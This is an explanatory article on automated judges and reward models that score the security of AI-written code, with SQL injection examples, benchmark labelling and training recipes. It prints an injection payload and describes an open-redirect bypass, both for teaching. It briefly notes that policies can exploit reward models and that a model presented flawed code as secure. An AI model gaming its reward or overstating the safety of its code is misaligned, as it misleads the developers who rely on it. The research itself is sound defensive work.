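# Security as a criterion in automated judging of AI-written code

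## What does it mean for an automated judge to prefer secure code?

In automated judging of code, a language model assesses programs, often ones that another language model wrote. Developers of coding models use such judges to compare models, to choose the best of several attempts at a task, and to supply the reward when they train a model to write code. Most judges assess correctness, but the person who runs one can have it assess speed, readability or security instead. A judge "prefers" secure code only in the sense that, given two programs for the same task, it ranks the one without the security weakness higher. Whether that ranking is right depends on who decides which program is secure.

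### One lookup, written twice

Suppose a web application has to fetch a user's record by name. Here are two ways to write the lookup in Python, adapted from a login example in *Secure coding for web applications* (2025):

```python
# Version A
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))

# Version B
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

Version B joins the visitor's text to a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Version A is a parameterised query, which sends the command with a question mark as a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately.

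Both versions pass an ordinary test that stores a user called Maria, looks her up by name and checks that her record comes back. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` into the name field, however, the first quotation mark closes the name early in version B and the rest becomes part of the command. The command then selects every user whose name is empty or for whom 1 equals 1, which is every user in the table. Version A, which uses a parameterised query, returns nothing because no user has that name. *A.S.E* (2025), a benchmark for the security of generated code, points out that with a parameterised query the database parses the command before it receives the value, so the visitor's input can only be data.

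This attack is SQL injection. The weakness behind it is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry describes a kind of mistake rather than a bug in a particular product. The catalogue's research view has 944 entries, according to *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026). Versions A and B form a secure-vulnerable pair, meaning two programs for the same task, one of which has a known weakness that the other lacks. Researchers test judges on collections of such pairs.

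Current models rarely make this mistake in its textbook form. For *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns*, Rashidi (2026) collected code for 31 security-sensitive tasks from nine models and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Simple pattern detectors found SQL built by joining strings in 12% of the relevant human answers and in none of the models' samples. The mistake still occurs in less obvious places. NocoBase, a platform for building applications without programming, pasted the keys of stored records into a query that loaded a record's parents. A user who stored a key containing SQL could read rows from an unrelated table, including password hashes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this case in *AuraForge* to study how well tests catch such flaws.

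### Why tests of function cannot reward security

Code-writing models are usually rewarded when their programs pass a set of tests. Versions A and B then get the same reward, so training does not favor either one. More tests of the same kind will not help much, because they check functional correctness. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) distinguishes functional correctness, which concerns the intended relation between input and output, from security correctness, which concerns confidentiality, integrity and availability under attack. A tester who happened to try the name O'Brien would see version B crash, but would probably report a bug in how it handles apostrophes and miss the security flaw.

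In practice, models often write code that works but is insecure. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, passed the functional tests on 84.4% of the 186 tasks in the SusVibes benchmark, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 21.5%. These tasks are especially hard to complete securely, because each comes from a real feature whose human authors had introduced a vulnerability. The problem was less frequent on 119 short, single-function tasks. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) followed seven families of models over three generations and found that the newest flagships still wrote working but insecure code in 13% to 28% of attempts. *False Security Confidence in Benign LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives a name to the danger that users will see the tests pass and assume the program is safe.

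Rewarding security alone has the opposite problem, because a program that does nothing is very hard to attack. Al Mamun and Uddin show a subtler case. They asked a model for a function that stores user-supplied values in the header of a web response. Without further guidance, the model wrote a function that worked but let an attacker insert extra header lines. When they gave the model descriptions of relevant weaknesses, its function blocked the attack but also rejected a valid list of languages, so it failed the functional test. A useful reward has to value security without rewarding code that achieves it by breaking required functionality.

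One remedy is the exploit test, which runs the program and attacks it. Such tests are scarce and hard to write well. The NocoBase maintainers wrote tests for their own repair that required its exact SQL text. Wang and colleagues ran these tests on four solutions by coding agents that fixed the vulnerability in other ways, and all four failed. Exploit tests also need a program that runs. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) argue in *Themis* that this limits training to self-contained code, which is rare in real projects, where most files depend on other files and libraries.

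People could read the code instead, but they are slow and expensive. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called human evaluation problematic, chiefly because of the time, cost and specialised knowledge it takes. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that three developers' votes on one pair of programs cost $6.10 at California's minimum wage, about 120,000 times as much as a verdict from one of the paper's small trained models. An automated judge only reads the code, so it needs no working installation or attack script, but it can be wrong about what the code would do.

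### Three forms of judge

He et al. define a judge as a function that takes a type of evaluation, a criterion, one or more items and, optionally, a reference solution. It returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions. The evaluation can be point-wise (score one item), pair-wise (compare two) or list-wise (rank several). For code, three ways of building the function matter most.

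A prompted judge is a general language model that receives its instructions in words. The template of Liu and colleagues contains the programming task, the two programs, the criterion, and an instruction to give brief feedback followed by a sentence stating which program is better. A script then searches the reply for that sentence. This kind of judge needs no extra training, and a person can check the reasons it gives. But it may decline to choose, or call both programs equally bad, even when told to give a definite answer.

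A pairwise preference model has had training for the comparison itself. It reads the same four things, but in the version that Liu and colleagues call classification it produces a single token, "A" or "B". The verdict goes to the letter with the higher probability:

choose A if P("A" | task, code A, code B, criterion) > P("B" | task, code A, code B, criterion)

A one-token verdict takes little compute but comes without reasons. Such a model might learn to favour whichever program comes first, so the training data included every pair in both orders.

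A reward model reads one program at a time and gives it one number. To turn two numbers into a preference, Paul and colleagues, like many others, use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the sigmoid converts their difference to a value between 0 and 1. If the parameterised query scores 1.2 and the string-joining one 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability is about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Because only the difference counts, scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 0.69, so a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean "secure". The 0.69 is the model's estimate of how likely version A is to win the comparison, by the standard of whatever comparisons it learned from, and not the probability that version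 A is safe.

A reward model needs ten calls to score ten candidate programs, which can then be sorted by score, while a pairwise model needs 45 calls to compare every pair. Paul and colleagues add that pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, which cannot happen with single scores. They also found that when judges write their scores as text, the scores are often too coarse to separate programs of similar quality.

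### What the score is for

All three forms can take a criterion prompt, which is text that names the quality to assess. The prompt matters because good qualities can conflict. For example, SHA-1 and SHA-256 both compute a fingerprint of some data. SHA-1 usually runs faster, but SHA-256 is much harder to forge, so a judge may rightly favour SHA-1 for efficiency and SHA-256 for security. In the reward models of Paul and colleagues, the score therefore depends on the criterion prompt, the task and the program. The same program can receive one score for readability and a different one for security.

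A developer can use the resulting score to rank outputs without changing the coding model. The model writes eight versions of the lookup, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The score can also be used to train the coding model, which is then called the policy. The policy writes programs, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring programs become more likely. The functional tests rewarded versions A and B equally, but with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, training can favor the higher-scoring version. A pairwise judge can also be used for training, by marking the better program in each of many pairs from which the policy then learns. If the judge repeatedly makes the same mistake during training, the policy can learn to write the kind of code the judge wrongly prefers, whereas a mistake in ranking affects only one answer.

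Before trusting a judge with either job, researchers measure its preference accuracy: the share of pairs in which it picks the version labelled better. Guessing gives 50%. Some judges refuse to choose, and Liu and colleagues count each such tie as half a correct answer, which is what a coin toss would earn on average:

preference accuracy = (correct choices + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Counting each undecided pair as half right is fair on average, but it hides how often a judge is wrong or undecided. On 100 pairs, a judge that is right on 70 and wrong on 30 scores 70%, and so does a judge that is right on 50, wrong on 10 and undecided on 40. The second judge might be the better filter in front of a human reviewer, but the score would not show it. The same rule applies to people, and it shaped the low security score of the developers in this study, who called most of the pairs equally secure.

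This measure shows the effect of a criterion prompt. When Liu and colleagues left the criterion empty, the accuracy of one of their trained judges on security pairs fell from 95.2% to 82.6%, and that of a smaller one fell from 91.8% to 73.9%. Both still did far better than chance, so they had some preference for secure code without the prompt, but a good part of their accuracy depended on it.

High preference accuracy is a reason for some confidence in a reward model. Paul and colleagues use this measure partly because earlier work found that it is associated with better results after training, but they warn that a policy can sometimes exploit a reward model with high accuracy.

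### Secure according to whom?

Preference accuracy is measured against a label that is assumed to be correct. In a secure-vulnerable pair, a person or tool has already labelled one version as better. Often the label comes from a static analyser, which looks for insecure patterns in source code without running it. An analyser with a rule against joining strings into SQL would flag version B wherever it appeared.

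A security expert would also want to know where `name` comes from. If the program takes it from its own fixed list, no attacker can reach the query, and the expert may call version B poor style but harmless. The expert may also find a fault in version A that no rule covers, such as a missing check on whether the requester is allowed to see the record.

Ordinary developers use yet another standard and pick the version that looks better to someone with a job to finish. In one pair from Liu and colleagues, both programs look up a running process by its number. One uses `os.popen`, which passes the command through the system's shell, so a malicious command entered as part of the number would run. The other uses `subprocess.run`, which starts the program directly and treats the same input as text. The label favours `subprocess.run` for sound technical reasons, but all three developers who saw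 the pair chose `os.popen`.

A judge can therefore be compared with an analyser's labels, experts' verdicts or developers' choices, so the claim that it "matches human security preferences" is unclear unless we know which humans are meant. Even 100% agreement with an analyser's labels cannot support the claim, because the comparison includes no person's preferences. Agreement with experts would be evidence that the judge recognises real weaknesses. Agreement with developers would be evidence that it predicts what programmers choose, which is useful to know about a product but may be weak evidence of its safety. For example, a judge that perfectly predicted the choices of those three developers would match human preferences and still pick `os.popen`.

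## Who decides which version of the code is secure?

In current datasets of secure-vulnerable code pairs, the label "better" comes from a static analyser, the software project's maintainers, people who review the code to label it, or a test that attacks the program. These sources can disagree about the same pair, and a judge inherits the mistakes of whichever source supplied its labels.

### Labels from a static analyser

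The security part of CodePrefBench, the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, derives from the Insecure Code Detector, an analyser built at Meta. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector's 189 rules, which each match a risky pattern in source code and together cover 50 CWEs in eight programming languages. The team ran the detector over a large body of open-source code and turned the places it flagged into test tasks for code-writing models. The Python part of the resulting benchmark, CyberSecEval, contains 351 flagged weaknesses.

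Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to repair each of the 351. They then reran the analysers to check that each repair had removed the problem, and ended up with 207 pairs. GPT-4o also wrote a task description for each pair, general enough not to favour either version. Before showing the pairs to a judge, they removed all comments and shuffled the order of the two versions.

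The label "secure" therefore means that the analysers flagged the original code but not the repaired version. Bhatt and colleagues say that their rules look for insecure coding practices and do not identify specific vulnerabilities, so an alarm does not prove that an attack is possible. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove much about the repaired version either, because GPT-4o may have replaced the flagged pattern with a fault that no rule covers. It may also have broken the program, and the procedure does not include running the repaired code. The procedure also favours weaknesses with a standard repair, because a flaw became a pair only if the analysers no longer flagged the code after GPT-4o's repair. This may be one reason why many judges score almost perfectly on these pairs.

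To measure how often such an analyser is wrong, Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 model-written programs per language by hand and compared their labels with the detector's. Of the programs the detector flagged, 96% were insecure (its precision), and it caught 79% of all the insecure programs (its recall). The team considers this good enough to measure a model's general tendency over hundreds of tests. The recall figure is probably too high. Every test task came from a place where the detector had already found something, so the programs were likely to contain the kinds of mistake it has rules for.

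Recall looks much worse when the test starts from the CWE catalogue instead of the tool. Siddiq and Santos (2022), in *SecurityEval Dataset*, gave GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, 130 Python prompts covering 75 CWEs. They inspected each answer for the one weakness its prompt targeted and found it in 96 of the 130 (74%). CodeQL, GitHub's own analyser, reported the weakness in 24 answers (18%), and Bandit, an analyser for Python, in 14 (11%). Even if all 24 CodeQL alarms were correct, CodeQL found only a quarter of the weaknesses that the inspection found. The counting method may explain part of the gap, because an alarm counted only if it carried the same CWE number as the prompt. A correct alarm under a neighbouring number would have been recorded as a miss.

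### Matching totals, wrong verdicts

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compares analysers with human reviewers program by program. The study used 108 Python tasks, each designed around one entry in the CWE Top 25, a list of prominent weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each task, 1,080 in total, criticising and revising its own drafts. One trained reviewer checked every program for its task's target weakness. A second independently checked one program per task, and a faculty expert settled the disagreements that the two could not resolve through discussion.

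The two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.94 on the 108 programs they both read. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means complete agreement.

By this standard 61% of the programs were secure. The analyser Semgrep passed 60% as secure and CodeQL passed 80%. Anyone who saw only Semgrep's total would think it almost exactly right. Yet Semgrep agreed with the human verdict on only 65% of the individual programs, and CodeQL on 61%. The following table, worked out from the published totals for Semgrep, shows how this can happen in every 100 programs:

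| | Semgrep: secure | Semgrep: vulnerable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewers: secure | 43 | 18 | 61 |
| Reviewers: vulnerable | 17 | 22 | 39 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Semgrep raised 18 false alarms and missed 17 vulnerable programs. It therefore flagged almost the same number of programs as the reviewers did, although 35 of its 100 verdicts were wrong. A tool that passed every program would have agreed with the reviewers on 61, only four fewer than Semgrep. From the numbers in the table, chance agreement is about 52%, so the kappa between Semgrep and the reviewers is only about 0.27.

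The published results for CodeQL are slightly inconsistent. Firouzi and Ghafari report a recall of 34% and a precision of 67%, which would imply agreement on about 68% of programs, but the published agreement is 61%. Whichever figure is right, CodeQL missed about two thirds or more of the vulnerable programs. Requiring both tools to flag a program raised precision to 76% but lowered recall to 30%.

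Errors that cancel out in a total still mislabel individual training pairs. Suppose someone made pairs by randomly drawing one program that Semgrep had flagged and one that it had passed, at the rates in the table. In about 39% of the pairs, only the flagged program would have the target weakness, so the label would be right. In about 13%, only the passed program would have it, so the label would be wrong. In the remaining 48%, both or neither would have it, but the label would still mark one as more secure. CodePrefBench should do better, because its secure version is a repair of the flagged one and its detector raised few false alarms in Meta's check. Its main risk is that a repaired version still has a weakness the analysers cannot detect.

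One of GPT-4o's programs had such a weakness. It was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com, and it compared each address with a text pattern. An attacker could write an address that starts with example.com, continues with an @ sign and ends with the attacker's own domain. Browsers treat the text before the @ as a user name, so the visitor would land on the attacker's site. The analysers flagged nothing, and GPT-4o frequently presented the code as secure. When Firouzi and Ghafari mentioned the risk of open redirects in the prompt, the model found and fixed the flaw.

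The human labels have limits too. The reviewers looked only for each task's target CWE, so a program in the "secure" 61% may contain other weaknesses. Both analysers often flagged other CWEs, and nobody checked whether those alarms were right. The study also covers only one model, one language and two analysers. Still, it tests a widespread practice. Firouzi and Ghafari reviewed nine studies of secure code generation published in 2025. Eight used static analysers, and four of those had no manual inspection.

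### Labels from merged security fixes

Paul and colleagues took most of the security labels in their benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, from the history of open-source projects. Such projects record each change as a commit. An outside contributor usually proposes changes in a pull request, which a maintainer can merge or reject. If a commit fixes a security problem, the versions of the file before and after it form a pair.

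To find such commits, Paul and colleagues searched the public archives of GitHub, a code-hosting site, for single-file changes in openly licensed projects. Language models supplied search terms for each criterion, and the researchers used the results to train a classifier that found more commits of the same kind. They kept a commit only if it was part of a merged pull request, was made between June 2019 and January 2021, and had not been reverted. The project also needed at least 15 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), five contributors and ten reported issues. Several large models then had to agree that the change had one clear purpose. Finally, a model wrote an instruction that either version of the file could satisfy.

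People decided which version counts as better in these pairs. A contributor thought the old file needed changing, a maintainer who could have refused the change accepted it, and the project did not undo it. The contributor and maintainer could see the surrounding files and knew how the program was used, so a merged fix can address problems that no analyser has a rule for.

However, a merge reflects a maintainer's judgment, which isn't always backed by proof. Some fixes guard against an attack that nobody has shown to be possible, and others close one hole but leave a second one open in the same file. The label therefore shows only that the maintainer preferred the new file to the old one, not that anyone could have exploited the old file or that the new one would withstand an attack.

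Models also helped produce these labels by classifying which changes were security fixes. Maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability quietly under a vague commit message, and this kind of search would probably miss those fixes. The restriction to single files excludes fixes that add a check in one file and call it from another. It also leaves a judge without the surrounding code that the maintainer could consult.

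The benchmark has about 8,900 pairs, and the counts that Paul and colleagues give for each language add up to 991 security pairs. Of these, 769 come from the commit search. Python, Ruby, JavaScript and Java account for 613 of the 769, while C and C++, where memory errors are a common source of vulnerabilities, account for only 73. Another 173 security pairs come from CodePrefBench, fewer than the 207 in the original. A further 27 use Copilot programs that triggered CodeQL rules, and the last 22 come from two older collections of security fixes.

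About 78% of the security pairs therefore come from the commit search, and about 20% depend on an analyser's rules. A judge's overall security score on this benchmark mostly measures agreement with maintainers. Its score on CodePrefBench measures agreement with analysers, so the two scores can differ even if neither set of pairs is harder.

### Labels from people who read the code

Human annotation can mean two different tasks. One is to ask developers which program they would rather use. Liu and colleagues did this for the general preference part of CodePrefBench, with three of their 18 developers voting on each pair. Of the 309 programming tasks they started with, 145 remained after they removed pairs with conflicting votes. Removing those pairs makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the cases in which competent people have reason to disagree.

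For the security pairs, Liu and colleagues kept the analysers' labels and scored the developers' votes against them. The developers spent an average of nine minutes on a security or efficiency pair, compared with 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair. A judge trained on the developers' votes instead would have learned what they noticed in nine minutes, along with mistakes such as choosing `os.popen`.

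Researchers can also ask trained reviewers whether a program contains a particular weakness, as Firouzi and Ghafari did. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.94), in large part because the question was narrow. A reviewer looking for SQL injection knows which lines to read and what a safe version looks like. Whether a program is secure overall is harder to judge because that depends on who might attack and what they could gain, and experts agree much less on such verdicts. Researchers can get consistent labels by naming the weakness in advance, but a program with a safe query and no access control then still counts as secure.

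### Labels from an attack

Exploit tests can also supply labels. CWEval, the 119-task benchmark that Santos de Moura and colleagues used, covers 31 CWEs in five languages. For each task, a model receives the opening of a source file, with a comment describing what the function should do, and completes the function. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to trigger the weakness. For the user lookup from the previous section, the test could enter `' OR '1'='1` as the name and check whether the function returns other users' records.

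Each CWEval task also comes with a secure-vulnerable pair of reference solutions. Both pass the functional tests, but only the secure one passes the security test, so the labels are based on how working programs behaved under attack. An analyser's label doesn't show whether a program works or how it behaves under attack.

BaxBench applies the idea to complete server applications. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, its attacks succeed against around half of the applications that pass its functional tests. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DUALGAUGE* that BaxBench uses attack inputs handwritten for specific CWEs. Their benchmark, DualGauge-Bench, has 307 tasks covering 90 CWE categories. Language models proposed tests, which people then checked, merged and extended.

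Each security test in DualGauge-Bench specifies an attack and an outcome the attack must not achieve. A program passes if the attack fails, whether the program rejects the input, cleans it or hands it to a safe library function. This avoids the problem with the NocoBase maintainers' tests, which accepted only one form of repair. It also partly answers the expert's question about who controls the input, because the test defines the attacker.

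Even so, a program's output does not always show whether an attack worked. Patir and colleagues describe two functions that receive a file path they should not open. Both return nothing and exit without an error, but the secure function rejects the path at once, while the vulnerable one tries to open the file and happens to fail. Only a record of the steps each function took shows the difference. DualGauge, the system that runs the benchmark, uses a language model to read that record and give the verdict.

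The verdict in DualGauge therefore comes from a judge, but its job is easier than reading code alone because it is given the attack, the required outcome and the record of the run. Patir and colleagues checked it against human labels on 307 verdicts, about half of them on security. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.895. On the security verdicts alone, F1 ranged from 0.84 to 0.88 under four other wordings of the prompt. The weakest results, 0.67 to 0.75, were for SQL injection and code injection, but those groups had only five or six cases each.

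Running the programs introduces its own errors. Patir and colleagues examined 120 failed C++ programs by hand and found that 96 of the failures were genuine, 22 occurred because the test environment lacked a library, and two were caused by faults in the system that ran the programs. Somebody also has to devise an attack for each new kind of weakness and a way to tell whether it succeeded. Covering 90 categories is therefore a lot for an exploit benchmark, even though they are a small part of the CWE catalogue.

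A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a program that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Patir and colleagues examined ten cases in which models' programs had failed security tests on input handling. In nine, the program contained a defence, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden characters, but it did not cover the attack in the test. With a less thorough attack, some of those programs would probably have passed and been labelled "secure".

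### What the labels teach a judge

During training, a judge is given the winner of each pair of code versions but not the reason it won, so it learns whatever separates winners from losers across many pairs. From an analyser's labels, it can learn the patterns behind the analyser's rules, such as preferring a parameterised query to a joined string, and it may well apply them to code that the rules would not match exactly. But it cannot learn from these labels to avoid a weakness that the analyser never reports. If a repair removes a weakness that the analyser reports and introduces one that it doesn't, the label trains the judge to prefer the version with the new weakness.

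The analyser's omissions also affect testing. A judge that correctly objects to a bad repair in CodePrefBench loses a point, so a careful security expert could score below a judge that has only learned the analyser's rules. Testing a judge on more pairs from the same analyser will not expose the problem, because those pairs have the same omissions. Using the analyser as the reward in training will not expose it either, because a policy is not rewarded for avoiding weaknesses that the analyser does not report.

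A judge trained on maintainers' fixes can learn about a wider range of problems, along with the habits and priorities of the projects that made the fixes. One trained on developers' votes learns what programmers find convincing. Exploit tests give the firmest evidence about particular attacks, but mostly on small programs written for the purpose, so a judge trained on them may learn little about flaws that arise from how the parts of a large system interact. A judge trained on one kind of label is therefore best tested on another. The reference pairs in CWEval would suit a judge trained on analysers' labels, because they are labelled by whether an attack succeeded, without relying on an analyser.

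## How is a judge trained to score security?

To turn labels into a judge, developers have to choose what it reads, what it outputs, and which outputs training should make more likely. In four designs published between 2024 and 2026, developers took an openly available language model that could already read code and trained it further on better and worse programs. The designs differ most in what the model has to judge: which of two programs is better, how good one program is, whether it has a particular weakness, or whether the latest lines have introduced one.

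### Learning from corrections

Liu and colleagues trained their pairwise preference models with CodeFavor, a 2024 method they call the first open recipe for training such models for code. Training one takes tens of thousands of pairs, each with a task description and a stated criterion. No such collection existed, so they used a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to produce the pairs in two ways. In this role, the model is called the critic.

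Commit-Instruct starts from a real commit, its message, and the code before and after it. The critic explains the change and discards the commit if the change is trivial or unclear. Otherwise it writes a task that both versions could answer, states the criterion on which the new version is better, and rewrites both versions to bring out the difference. Suppose a commit replaced the string-joining user lookup with a parameterised query and also renamed a variable. The critic might write the task "fetch a user's record by name", give security as the criterion, and leave out the renaming. The method produced 20,641 pairs from 22,469 Python commits.

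The other method, Critic-Evol, uses no human corrections. A smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writes a program, and the critic reviews it. If the critic finds a significant fault, it states the criterion and writes a better version. The draft and the revision form a pair, with the revision as the winner. The critic revised 82% of the drafts for 50,661 tasks, which gave 41,595 pairs. Liu and colleagues removed the comments from these programs because a model's comments can make faulty code seem correct.

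In a Critic-Evol pair, the critic supplies the criterion, the revised program that wins and the verdict, and no analyser or exploit test confirms that the revision is more secure. If the critic marks a hole as fixed when it is still open, the judge is trained on that error.

The choice of critic can affect how well a judge scores security. Liu and colleagues trained judges from Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on three sets of Critic-Evol pairs. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote the drafts and the 70-billion one reviewed them, the judge chose the version labelled secure in 95.7% of CodePrefBench's security pairs. The figure fell to 87.0% when the smaller Llama reviewed its own drafts. It was 89.4% when the larger one did both jobs, even though the critic was the same model as in the best run. Liu and colleagues suspect that models favour their own work, and the larger Llama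 did accept more of its own drafts (22%) than of the smaller model's (18%). Another reason may be that a stronger model's drafts contain fewer obvious security mistakes for the judge to learn from.

CodeFavor has a classification version, trained to raise the probability of the winning program's letter, and a generation version, trained to write feedback that ends in a verdict. On security, the generation version did better with two of the four starting models, the classification version did better with one, and they tied on the other.

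To produce the final models, Liu and colleagues trained one copy of each starting model on the commit pairs and another on the critic's revisions, then averaged the two copies' weights. For all four starting models, the averaged classifier scored 1.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher on security pairs than a classifier trained on both datasets at once.

Leaving comments in the code had a less predictable effect. With comments in both the training and test programs, security accuracy fell from 91.8% to 79.2% for a judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, but only from 95.2% to 94.7% for the one based on Mistral Nemo.

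### One model for five criteria

A CodeFavor model can only compare programs, whereas Themis-RM, a family of reward models that Paul and colleagues released in 2026, gives each program a separate score. The Themis-RM models have between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and are built on Qwen3, a series of open models from Alibaba.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model trains twice on more than 110,000 preference pairs, mostly general ones, which teach it broad ideas such as relevance and helpfulness. In the second, it trains once on more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages, covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. Many of these pairs come from the same kind of commit search as the Themis benchmark. To keep training and test data separate, Paul and colleagues took the training commits from different projects and from before March 2019,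 earlier than any in the benchmark. Other pairs come from programming contests, or from language models that put bugs into working programs on purpose.

During training, the criterion prompt names a single criterion in about 65% of the examples, lists all five in 20%, and is absent in 15%. The examples with all five criteria or no prompt also train the model to score general quality.

For each pair, training tries to lower a quantity called the loss:

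loss = −log sigmoid(r_c − r_r) − λ · log p(y_c | p, x) + μ · (r_c + r_r)²

Here r_c is the score of the chosen program, r_r the score of the rejected one, y_c the text of the chosen program, p the criterion prompt and x the task. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third terms. The published formula also applies the minus sign to the third term, which would reward large scores. Paul and colleagues describe that term as a restraint on the size of scores, so they presumably intended the plus sign used here.

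The Bradley-Terry term, −log sigmoid(r_c − r_r), trains the model to score the chosen program above the rejected one. With the earlier scores of 1.2 for the parameterised query and 0.4 for the string-joining one, the term is about 0.37. If the scores were swapped, it would be about 1.17. Training therefore adjusts the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly, and very little on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

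The language-modelling term, weighted by λ, is small when the model assigns a high probability to the chosen program given the task. Training on a fixed set of pairs can teach a model shortcuts that happen to separate winners from losers in that set. Also training the model to keep predicting good code helps it retain what it already knew about programs.

The penalty on score size, weighted by μ, is needed because the Bradley-Terry term depends only on the difference between two scores, so it is the same for 1.2 and 0.4 as for 101.2 and 100.4. The penalty squares the sum of the two scores, which gives 2.56 for the small pair and more than 40,000 for the large one. It is zero when the scores are equally far on either side of zero, such as 0.4 and −0.4. This keeps scores in a range where they are more reliable, but the sign of a score still doesn't show whether code is secure, since two vulnerable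 programs can receive one positive and one negative score. The penalty also has to be weak, because when Paul and colleagues raised μ to 0.1 or 0.5, the scores varied too little and accuracy fell.

Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the recipe removed or changed to find out which parts matter. The table gives each version's preference accuracy on their benchmark.

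| Version of the 8B model | Security pairs | All pairs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full recipe | 93.3% | 89.8% |
| Without the language-modelling and score-size terms | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Also without the first training stage | 89.0% | 85.1% |
| Without criterion prompts | 91.9% | 87.9% |
| Trained on security pairs only | 87.3% | 73.4% |
| Trained on correctness pairs only | 75.6% | 78.6% |
| Five single-criterion models merged | 78.4% | 77.1% |

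The model trained only on security pairs scored six points lower on security than the model trained on everything. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that training on one criterion helps with the others. This is plausible, since the ability to work out what a program does should help a model identify how an attacker could misuse it. But the security-only model was also trained on far fewer pairs, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of varied criteria from the benefit of more data. The security-only model also did poorly on other criteria, scoring 58.8% on readability and 60.1% on speed.

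Paul and colleagues trained a separate model without criterion prompts, and its security accuracy was only 1.4 points lower, or about 14 of the 991 security pairs, while its readability accuracy was four points lower. Liu and colleagues left the criterion empty for CodeFavor models that had been trained to expect one, and security accuracy dropped by 13 to 18 points. Because of this difference in training, the two results are not fully comparable. A general criterion worked nearly as well as a security-specific one for CodeFavor, with one judge's accuracy falling from 95.2% to 92.3% and the other's staying at 91.8%.

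The choice of test pairs probably hides some of the value of naming a criterion in the prompt. Because the commits have a single purpose, the more secure file in a security pair is usually also better overall, so a model can answer correctly even if the prompt doesn't mention security. The prompt should matter more for a choice such as SHA-1 against SHA-256, where the faster option is less secure, but pairs made from single-purpose fixes seldom contain such conflicts.

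Merging helped CodeFavor but worked badly here. The merged model was nine points worse on security than the model trained only on security. Paul and colleagues blame the Bradley-Terry term because it constrains only the differences between scores, so separately trained models can end up with very different scales. They say their penalty on score size was too weak to prevent this. CodeFavor's two copies were both trained to choose between the same two letters, each on a mixture of criteria, which may be why averaging them worked better.

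The mix of programming languages in the training data matters too. Across all criteria, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 Python pairs reached 86.0% on Python but only 72.1% on C. With 50,000 pairs spread over all eight languages, it reached 85.2% on Python and 84.6% on C. This is a practical concern for security because many of the worst mistakes in C involve memory that a Python programmer never handles directly.

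### Checking for one named weakness

A Themis-RM score ranks programs but does not show whether any of them is vulnerable. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) built a judge to determine this as part of SecCoderX, a system for training code-writing models to produce more secure code. The judge receives a program and the number of a suspected CWE, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict of vulnerable or not vulnerable.

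Wu and colleagues could not simply use a static analyser to score security during training, because the policy generates thousands of programs at each step and analysers such as CodeQL are slow. Many analysers also need code that compiles, but the policy often generates only a single function.

Datasets for vulnerability detection contain many real programs with labels, but they don't explain the labels. Wu and colleagues therefore gave labelled programs to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it write a three-part analysis of each. The analysis describes what the code does, lists weaknesses that code of this kind might have, and then examines whether each one is present. For the user lookup, it might describe how the function builds a database query from a name, list SQL injection as a possible weakness, and then trace the name into the query string. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate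 GPT-4.1's analyses, a technique known as distillation. The training data consisted of about 37,000 examples covering 144 CWEs and nine programming languages.

The teacher model, GPT-4.1, had the dataset's label when it wrote each analysis. This keeps the verdicts consistent with the dataset, but the analysis can then simply justify the given label. If the label is wrong, the teacher model still has to argue convincingly for it, and the judge learns that argument.

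The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. For each program, the judge wrote ten analyses, each with a verdict. A verdict received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. If seven of the ten verdicts are right, the average is 0.7, so the algorithm makes the seven right answers more likely and the three wrong ones less likely. If all ten are right, the judge learns nothing from that program. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a faulty analysis that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one.

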